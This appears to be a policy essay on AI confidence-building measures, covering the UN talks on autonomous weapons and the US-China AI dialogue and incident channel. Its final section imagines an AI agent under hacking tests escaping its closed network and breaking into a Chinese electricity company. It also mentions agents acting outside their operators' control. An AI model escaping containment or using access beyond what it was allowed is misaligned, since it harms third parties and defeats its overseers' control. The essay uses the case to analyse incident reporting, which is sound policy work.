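An article in War on the Rocks argues that better technology is unlikely to solve the verification problem, because each gain in assurance can expose more secrets. To confirm the size of a training run, a monitor might ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could reveal how quickly the country can mobilise its computers in a crisis and which sites do military work. A rival could also store the data and learn more from it years later with better AI. This is the problem Coe and Vaynman identified, made harder because nobody can know in advance how much the data will eventually reveal.

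The article proposes designing monitoring to reveal only whether a state is complying, and letting the inspected state check what the inspectors collected and kept. For example, special hardware might certify that a run stayed below the ceiling without disclosing how the laboratory carried it out. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is optimistic that new tools can make agreements credible without exposing states' or companies' secrets. According to War on the Rocks, this has not been proven to work against a government determined to cheat.

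Nobody has yet tested the whole system between rival states. The Institute for Progress wants the US government's AI testing institute and industry to set up test sites and build one fully verifiable data centre. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor computing abroad without the other side's cooperation. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western authors, recommends that the two countries work on methods that both can trust. It too finds that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. An American data centre that satisfied American inspectors would be a useful start, but Chinese engineers would also have to try to cheat its checks.

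Even a well-tested verification system would leave some doubt, and governments would have to decide how much they could accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections mattered because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but Moscow worried that inspectors would spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests and banned the kinds that each could detect from outside. A first agreement to limit AI might likewise cover training runs in the largest data centres and the visible behaviour of autonomous weapons, and leave out the software in command systems.

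## Which kind of measure do states say they would accept?

In late May 2024, UNIDIR held a closed workshop and asked delegates from all the UN's regional groups to score possible confidence-building measures for AI.

### The UNIDIR survey

The delegates scored sixteen options, which Puscas had grouped under ten headings. They gave each option two marks from 1 (none) to 4 (high). The mark for acceptability covered political acceptance and feasibility, and the mark for impact covered how much good the measure would probably do. These are the average marks for twelve of the options:

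| Option | Kind | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | Additive | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish good practice in testing AI | Additive | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold Track II dialogues between scientists | Additive | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Raise the misuse of AI in other disarmament bodies | Additive | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Hold military dialogues on scenarios that could escalate | Additive | 3.4 | 3.5 |
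| Pay for training in the legal review of weapons | Additive | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Agree on principles and limits for particular uses of AI | Partly restrictive | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Discuss AI safety terms and standards among national experts | Additive | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Publish how the government reviews the legality of weapons | Additive | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | Partly restrictive | 3.0 | 3.2 |
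| Set up a new international forum on AI safety | Additive, new institution | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Set up a UN expert group on CBMs for AI | Additive, new institution | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The delegates found new institutions less acceptable than restrictions. The two options that would create a new body averaged 2.65 for acceptability, the two that could include restrictions averaged 3.1, and the other twelve averaged about 3.4. So the delegates preferred additive measures to restrictions, but only by a modest margin and only when the measures didn't create a new body.

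Puscas suggests that some states feared duplicating existing talks and that small delegations lacked the staff to attend more of them. One participant warned against "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions", though others rated the new forum highly. Existing bodies can take up the subject without these problems. The United Nations advisory board on disarmament, for example, has made CBMs its theme for 2026 and 2027.

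Delegates expected limits on particular uses of AI to do the most good of any option, but they rated ten other options as more acceptable. Military dialogues scored almost as high as the limits on impact and higher on acceptability. Puscas thinks the limits may have been less acceptable because they would come in a politically binding document, while the dialogues would commit governments only to talking.

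Delegates rated national AI strategies the most acceptable option. Many governments still had no strategy, and writing one is politically easy. Delegates showed a similar preference when rating legal reviews, where they were more willing to help other countries review their weapons than to describe their own reviews.

### How much the scores can show

The survey does not measure support for banning any particular use of AI, because the option on limits also covered agreeing on priorities and principles. A delegate could have given it a 4 for the principles alone. The code of conduct also mixed clauses that restrict behaviour with clauses that add protocols.

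Small differences in the averages also mean little. If four delegates in a group of 20 each raised their mark by one point, the average would rise by 0.2. Puscas cautions that the results are illustrative and that a larger group might have answered differently.

An average also treats all states alike, although some matter far more to an agreement than others. Suppose 20 delegates scored the limits on particular uses. Fourteen marks of 4, two of 2 and four of 1 would average 3.2, and so would sixteen marks of 3 and four of 4. In the first case, four governments find the measure completely unacceptable. If they are the four with the most advanced military AI, the limits would apply only among the other sixteen. UNIDIR's charts show how the marks were spread, but the workshop's confidentiality rule prevents readers from matching marks to governments.

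Anonymity may have made the delegates franker, but it also meant that giving a measure a high mark did not commit them to it. Some participants said that most of the measures were desirable in theory and that they had marked them on how feasible they seemed at the time.

### The fear that CBMs will replace a treaty

A state may reject a restrictive CBM because it wants a stronger restriction. Puscas suggests this is one reason for the code of conduct's modest score. Some governments want a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons and may worry that promoting a voluntary code would weaken the case for one.

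In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, Pakistan and the Non-Aligned Movement insist that CBMs must not replace a treaty. Ten states, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, took the same position in 2022 in a proposed roadmap to binding rules. Pakistan also said that transparency measures make sense only when legal rules are in place, presumably because a report on a weapon is more useful when other states can compare it with an agreed standard.

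Other governments value CBMs for their own sake. A Russian paper of July 2022 discussed their role in collective security without linking them to a treaty. Türkiye argued in 2023 for a step-by-step approach, starting with CBMs to improve the conditions for further agreement. Britain expected any treaty to need CBMs, but added that CBMs did not rule out a treaty.

The treaty supporters' fear is reasonable. A government that opposes binding rules can attend talks on CBMs for years and present its attendance as progress. Diplomats also have limited time, and a three-person delegation drafting a code of conduct has less of it for a treaty. But if the opponents would have blocked the treaty anyway, giving up CBMs would leave states with neither. The talks that ended in November 2026 are some evidence on this point.

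### Three years of drafting

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In 2023 they told an expert group to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). That phrase let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same text.

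As it stood in December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (2025) both restricted behaviour and added protocols. It prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also required states to limit each weapon's targets, area and duration of operation, and to make sure that people could deactivate it in time. The protocols it added covered testing, training and internal investigation of incidents. It only encouraged states to exchange their practices for legal reviews, with exceptions for national security and commercial secrets.

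Some of the draft's restrictions would have changed little for a state that obeyed the laws of war, which already forbid attacks on civilians and inherently indiscriminate weapons. Its limits on area and duration could have stopped an army from using drones to search a whole province for a week, but the draft said only that states "should" adopt them.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, records the reactions. Austria complained that a few delegations had insisted on fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and wanted each state to decide for itself how people would control its weapons. Britain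 wanted to preserve the consensus, and China said it supported developing rules for new technologies within the convention.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 for the review conference they hold every five years. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations asked the members to negotiate a binding protocol within a year. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries also proposed opening negotiations.

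A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. His account comes from Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and relies partly on what delegates told him about closed meetings. It describes how the text changed:

| When | What the text proposed |
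|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | Elaborate an instrument |

The 2:00 version no longer promised a treaty, since it left the instrument's legal force to be decided later. Russia still objected, reportedly to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" as well as to the word "negotiate". If that report is right, Russia objected to restrictive content even without a legal duty to comply. The survey's average mark of 3.0 for a code of conduct is not very reassuring if one of the main military powers holds this position.

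The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. It is then due to recommend the instrument's legal form (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The members readily extended an existing group, which fits the survey's finding that governments mainly dislike new ones.

ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), a report in Spanish, names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of binding rules. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome of the talks a "significant achievement" because a binding agreement was still possible. But she also pointed out that the UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador,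 told reporters that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

Under the consensus rule, opponents could stop the treaty just by refusing the wording, so they did not need CBMs to do it. Treaty supporters would therefore probably have gained nothing that week by rejecting a code of conduct or an exchange of legal reviews. Their fear could still come true in 2028 if the experts recommend a voluntary instrument and the treaty's opponents then argue that a treaty is unnecessary.

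### Counting supporters

Published figures for support range from about 70 states to more than 160, partly because they measure different things. In August 2026 the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states, 66 of them members of the convention, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. It also counted more than 95 that spoke in favour of a treaty at the November conference. In October, 163 states in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, had backed a resolution that called for negotiating an instrument.

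A government gives up less by voting for that resolution than by joining a treaty, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding and "an instrument" could turn out to be a voluntary code. The resolution also passed by majority vote, so Russia could not block it as it could in Geneva. Campaigners have therefore suggested moving the negotiations to the General Assembly. They could probably get a treaty there, but the states that blocked one in Geneva could refuse to sign it.

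The United States has become less supportive of General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons. In December 2024 it was among 166 states that voted for one, while Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. A year later, the United States and Russia both voted against the next one.

### Voluntary texts on military AI

Governments have also written voluntary texts that cover all military AI, most of which is used for tasks other than choosing targets. The United States published its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. States that endorse it agree to review the legality of weapons, test systems throughout their lives, train the people who use them, and have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses. They should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended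 ways. Nearly all of these measures add protocols, and a government can adopt them without giving up any weapon it could lawfully use.

The February version had one clearly restrictive clause, under which states should keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. The November version omits it. The drafters may have taken it out because most of the governments that endorsed the revised text had no nuclear weapons, so the promise would have been irrelevant to them. American policy did not change, since the 2022 promise with Britain and France still stood and the one with China followed a year later.

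The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. Each summit produced a voluntary text, and the list of supporters has changed:

| Text | Support | Missing or opposed |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states, including China and the United States | Russia |
| Political Declaration, revised November 2023 | 60 states | China and Russia |
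| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Over 60 states, including the United States | China and Russia |
| UN General Assembly resolution on military AI, December 2024 | 159 votes | Russia and North Korea voted against |
| REAIM text, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending | China and the United States |

The Hague text mostly invited governments to share knowledge and develop national policies. The Seoul text was more specific and restored the nuclear promise that the American declaration had dropped. China attended the Seoul meeting but did not endorse the text. The nuclear clause was probably not the main obstacle, because China agreed to much the same idea with the United States two months later. Chinese officials may have objected to other parts of the text, or preferred to settle such matters directly with Washington or at the UN.

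Romansky counts the Seoul text and the first UN resolution on military AI among the signs of progress in 2024, but sees a wide gap between such principles and practice. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Russia voted against it, even though it required almost nothing of the states that voted for it.

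Support had fallen by the A Coruña summit, but its text was no more binding than the earlier ones, so a stronger legal commitment cannot explain the fall. For the United States, the drop in support fits the change in its UN votes on autonomous weapons, which suggests that its policy shifted more broadly after the administration changed in 2025.

These lists make additive measures look less widely acceptable than the UNIDIR survey does. Sixty governments have endorsed a declaration consisting almost entirely of additive measures, but China and Russia, the two whose military AI most worries Washington, have not. A government may refuse an undemanding text because a rival wrote it, or because signing would mean accepting that the rival's group should set the rules. Neither objection would appear in a survey that asked delegates to score measures without saying who would propose them.

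## How have the United States and China used both kinds of measure for AI?

The United States and China had several additive measures for communicating in military emergencies long before they discussed AI. They agreed on a direct link between their presidents in the late 1990s and on one between their defence ministries in 2008. In 1998 they signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers meet to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air.

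### Calls that went unanswered

In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. American officials telephoned their Chinese counterparts for hours without an answer. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, complained in 2021 that a hotline to Beijing had rung for hours in an empty room when Washington tried it. The Chinese military also refused to take a call about its balloon in February 2023.

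The equipment worked, but a Chinese officer who answers the telephone probably has no authority to say anything until the leadership has settled on a position, so it is safer for him to let it ring.

China has also cut off contact to show displeasure. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that the maritime meetings stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and resumed in April 2024. The American and Soviet navies, by contrast, kept up their yearly reviews even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. China could suspend an AI channel with the United States in the same way it suspended the maritime meetings.

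### From Woodside to Geneva

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. They agreed to restore military contacts and to have government experts discuss the risks of advanced AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel.

The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the large American delegation arrived with high hopes and was soon disappointed. The Chinese officials treated the danger of losing control of AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to American export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China.

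Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* blames a mismatch between the delegations. The Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, who moved on to politics and trade. That can't be the whole explanation, because the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists six Chinese bodies at the talks, including the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator. The Chinese delegation therefore had people who could have discussed AI safety if their instructions had allowed it.

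Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". This is an American's account of Chinese thinking, but the suspicion is easy to understand. The United States began unilaterally restricting China's supply of AI chips in 2022, and Chinese officials might well have seen later American proposals for safety limits as another way to keep China behind.

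The Geneva meeting was a conversation that imposed no limits, about as undemanding as a measure can be, and it still failed. Supporters of CBMs recommend small measures partly because they may lead to larger ones, so a government that fears the larger ones has a reason to be wary of the small ones too.

The Chinese officials' doubts about the danger also mattered because, in the threshold model, such doubts can make a measure not worth joining no matter how much a state trusts the other side.

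### A restriction before a channel

Six months after Geneva, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They agreed to this restriction before the two countries had any channel for reporting AI incidents, the opposite of the order we would expect if additive measures came first.

The Lima statement is narrow enough to allow software like that in Lin's example, which advises a leader but leaves the decision to the leader. The two presidents did not make the much broader promise that the Los Angeles Times describes, to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

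Neither side offered or requested inspections, so neither had to reveal anything about its nuclear forces. The United States had already made a similar promise with Britain and France in 2022. China had never announced any plan to let software launch its missiles, and its long-standing policy of not using nuclear weapons first gives it less reason than some states to want a very fast launch. Under the options test, both forces could probably still do everything they could do before the statement.

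In some ways, an incident channel demands more than a statement, which two presidents can issue in an afternoon. A channel needs staff, a definition of an incident and a willingness to admit embarrassing failures at short notice. The Lima statement therefore suggests that the effort and exposure a measure involves matter more than whether it adds a protocol or restricts behaviour, and it doesn't show that Beijing prefers restrictions.

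Sullivan called the statement "a breaking of the seal" and advised the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but the administration showed little interest. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, describes the results of the talks as modest. The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reports that there had been little further cooperation by the next summit, in May 2026.

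### Alarm over new models

In spring 2026 the American company Anthropic held back a new model, Mythos, because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel before President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May. One senior American official wanted a channel like those the two countries had in other fields, but said it was still undecided what form it would take and how formal it would be.

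The two governments may have feared different things. Washington worried about what such a model could do if it escaped control or criminals got hold of one. Daniel Remler, who had led AI policy at the US State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, said many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair" about catching up. Beijing may therefore have been more worried about an American cyberweapon than about an AI accident. Either worry could make a channel appealing to Beijing.

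Chinese scholars were also discussing accidents. The day before Trump's visit began, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing published a warning that one country might mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack, according to a summary in the newsletter aisafetychina. This is the main danger an incident channel is meant to reduce.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) carried the Chinese foreign ministry's announcement on 19 May. The White House had not yet formally announced the dialogue, though Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had more or less confirmed it in interviews, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Announcing the talks first was a change for China, which had treated the subject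 as academic two years earlier.

Rising alarm may have led to the dialogue, much as the Soviet-American hotline followed the Cuban Missile Crisis. But relations between Washington and Beijing were also improving. The two sides had a trade truce, and their presidents planned several meetings in one year. Alarm and goodwill grew at about the same time, so it is hard to know which contributed more.

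### The September agreement

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng discussed the channel the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Bessent's examples included AI agents that act outside their operators' control and cyberattacks by non-state groups. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Xinhua, 2026) describes these talks as part of the two countries' trade consultations.

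After the visit each government published its own account of what the presidents had agreed:

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI dialogue |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
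| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Both sides agreed on "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |

The substance is nearly identical. The Chinese wording in the first four rows comes from Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), and the reply about terminology comes from a foreign ministry statement quoted by Mint. Trump wrote that Xi had seemed to like the new name. The ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, and continued to use "artificial intelligence" in its own texts.

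The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so for now the difference is mostly one of labels. It could matter when someone has to decide whether to call. If a Chinese patrol drone with simple, five-year-old navigation software strayed towards an American ship, that would plainly be an AI-related incident. But an American official could argue that the drone wasn't super-intelligent and that the channel was meant for the most advanced models. The two governments can avoid this argument by listing the kinds of incident the channel covers.

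They have published no such list. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Neither government's account names the offices at each end of the channel.

American officials were careful to describe the agreement as adding protocols without restricting behaviour. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Xi went a little further when he met Trump. According to Global Times' *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-US relationship into action* (2026), he called for keeping AI under human control and for the two countries to use their respective strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", which was probably a complaint about American restrictions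 on chip exports.

### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Besides the direct channel and the exchange of testing practices, he expected the two sides to share ways to keep human judgement in command of the technology. The Straits Times also reports his warning to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. He did not say when the channel would open or how alerts would be sent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

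Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and talked about AI. China promised more cooperation on AI in its summary of the meeting, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on a restriction under which people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and AI should not carry out major military actions by itself.

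It isn't clear whether the planned session of the dialogue took place. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* report Bessent's account of a conversation between the presidents. Neither mentions a separate meeting of experts or reports that the channel had opened. The experts may have met without publicity, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange they had promised. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the two presidents agreed to set up "minimum guardrails", but the phrase could be a loose description of the same conversation, so it is weak evidence of anything more.

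The two militaries were more open about their own meetings. In September they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, and a working group on the subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that officers held the yearly maritime meeting in Shanghai in the same week as the summit. The published summaries of the November meetings do not mention AI, although these officers would have to deal with a stray autonomous boat.

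### A second promise about human control

The restriction Bessent described resembles the Lima statement but covers far more than nuclear weapons, and it is less certain that both sides agreed to it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both his account and Xinhua's, in which Xi said the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi had used much the same words in September. This wording expresses a general principle and does not mention military operations.

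Bessent's wording varied. Taken literally, a rule that people take part in every military decision involving AI would affect weapons that both navies already have. Some warships carry guns that can track an incoming missile and fire without a person approving each shot, because the crew would have only seconds to react. Neither navy is likely to switch this mode off. Later in the interview, Bessent said only that no major military operation should start without a person involved. That narrower rule is much easier to accept, because generals are unlikely to let a computer decide when to start a war.

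Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice. The two sides would first have to agree on what counts as "major" and at which point a person must be involved. Otherwise, an officer who approves a plan on Monday and leaves a drone swarm to carry it out all week might satisfy one government and alarm the other.

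Both restrictions on AI that the two countries have announced concern human control, and neither includes a way to check compliance. In 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama made another unverified promise, that their governments would not steal trade secrets by hacking, and set up a hotline for cyber incidents. That promise was much harder to keep than one not to let software start a nuclear war, because it meant they had to forgo useful information. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

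### One incident, from the first alarm to the call

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills on a closed network. On Friday night the agent escapes and breaks into the computers of an electricity company in Chengdu, China. Nobody in the US government ordered this or knows about it. The American company's engineers notice after four hours. Two hours later, the Chinese engineers find an intruder using American IP addresses.

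Washington can warn Beijing first only if the American company tells Washington within those two hours. California allows companies 15 days to report, and if a company took that long, Beijing would have to find out on its own.

The order matters because an early warning is much more believable than a later excuse. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 60% chance that an intrusion of this kind is an American operation. Suppose also that Washington would call before Beijing complained in half of accidents but only 5% of operations, because the call would expose its own spies. An unprompted call should then lower Beijing's estimate to about 13%. But if Washington waits for Beijing to complain and then blames an accident, it might give that explanation 95% of the time when it is true and 80% when it is false, so Beijing's estimate would fall only to about 56%.

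An American spy agency could exploit this by reporting its own operation as an accident when it expected to be caught. If it did so 30% of the time, an unprompted call would lower Beijing's estimate only to 47%. The channel is therefore more useful if neither side uses it to disguise an operation, though neither can be sure the other won't.

China would need domestic reporting too, in case a Chinese developer's agent broke into an American electricity company. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, generally within four hours. The rules were designed mainly for organisations whose own networks are affected, so a developer whose agent had broken into someone else's might not think of them. Chinese companies also often publish their models' weights, so anyone can run a copy, and the developer may not know what that copy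 has done. Brookings lists the treatment of these open models among the questions the dialogue has to settle.

Triolo suggests that any unauthorised access by an agent should meet the threshold for reporting, which would require the American company's government to report the break-in at once. Chan's threshold is serious harm, so an official might wait to see whether Chengdu lost power, and by then it would be too late to gain the advantage of calling first.

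Two levels of alert would avoid some of this trouble. The two governments could send a short written notice of any unauthorised access, and telephone about a threat to electricity, hospitals or military systems. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that both countries' leaders should quickly hear of an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems. She also distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. No government will report its own deliberate attack, so the channel could help with attacks only when criminals or other outsiders were responsible.

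Each country has to put one office in charge of AI incidents so that officials in the other know whom to call. Six Chinese bodies sent people to Geneva, and any of them might claim responsibility for handling an incident or try to avoid it. Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the talks on the American side, but the Treasury has no office staffed overnight to handle computer attacks.

The office in Beijing also needs permission to answer. The two governments could authorise duty officers in advance to confirm that a message has arrived and ask technical questions without commenting on who is to blame. That might make officers less afraid to answer. Regular test messages, like those operators sent over the Soviet-American hotline, would show whether anyone responds.

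To help the engineers in Chengdu, the Americans should say when the agent got in, which addresses it used and how to shut it out. They do not need to send the model, the test questions or the agent's full record of its reasoning. The hardest thing to share is the software flaw the agent exploited. The electricity company can't repair it without knowing what it is, but American electricity companies may use the same software, and Chinese hackers could use the warning to attack them before they fix the flaw. If the Chinese sent back a full list of the computers the agent reached, Washington would have a map of part of China's grid.

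The two offices could agree to send repair instructions before details of the flaw, and to use what they receive only for dealing with the incident. Neither could check whether the other kept the second promise. Triolo told VOA that the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that whether it lasted would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. If one office's warning were used against it, that office would probably send much vaguer warnings afterwards.

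### Chips and safety in the same hands

Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times in May that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they believed the first country to build the most powerful systems would win everything. The September agreement, which created a dialogue and a channel, made his assessment partly out of date, but it set no limits on development. The newspaper itself warned that Beijing might win concessions by arguing that it is behind. In Washington's view, earlier agreements with China on trade and cybersecurity put American companies at a disadvantage. Remler wanted the administration to approach any talks with "clear-eyed expectations".

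Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the relationship may not support much more than the limited results in September. He still expects dialogue to help each government understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would be content at first with a conversation about how each side sees those risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. The failure in Geneva suggests that even such a conversation is not guaranteed.

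Export controls could divert the talks again. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Mint reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent was therefore leading the talks on AI safety while his own department drafted new limits on Chinese AI. Bessent and He Lifeng also negotiate over tariffs, so either could easily trade progress on the channel for a concession elsewhere.

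In Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby suggests that Washington consider loosening its chip export controls in return for an AI safety pact. Triolo argues that describing China's progress as the result of loopholes and illicit copying will make technical talks harder. Supporters of the controls would reply that a concession on chips would have permanent effects, because China would keep the models it trained with them even if it later left the pact.

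An incident channel is a poor bargaining tool because both countries lose if an escaped agent shuts down a power station and nobody explains what happened, whatever they have agreed about chips. It would be safer for officials outside the trade talks to run the channel, and for both governments to promise not to suspend it in protest. China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures over the new chip restrictions, and the trade truce expires in January 2027. If the channel is open by then, a routine test message sent during that dispute would give Washington some idea of whether Beijing will answer in a real emergency.
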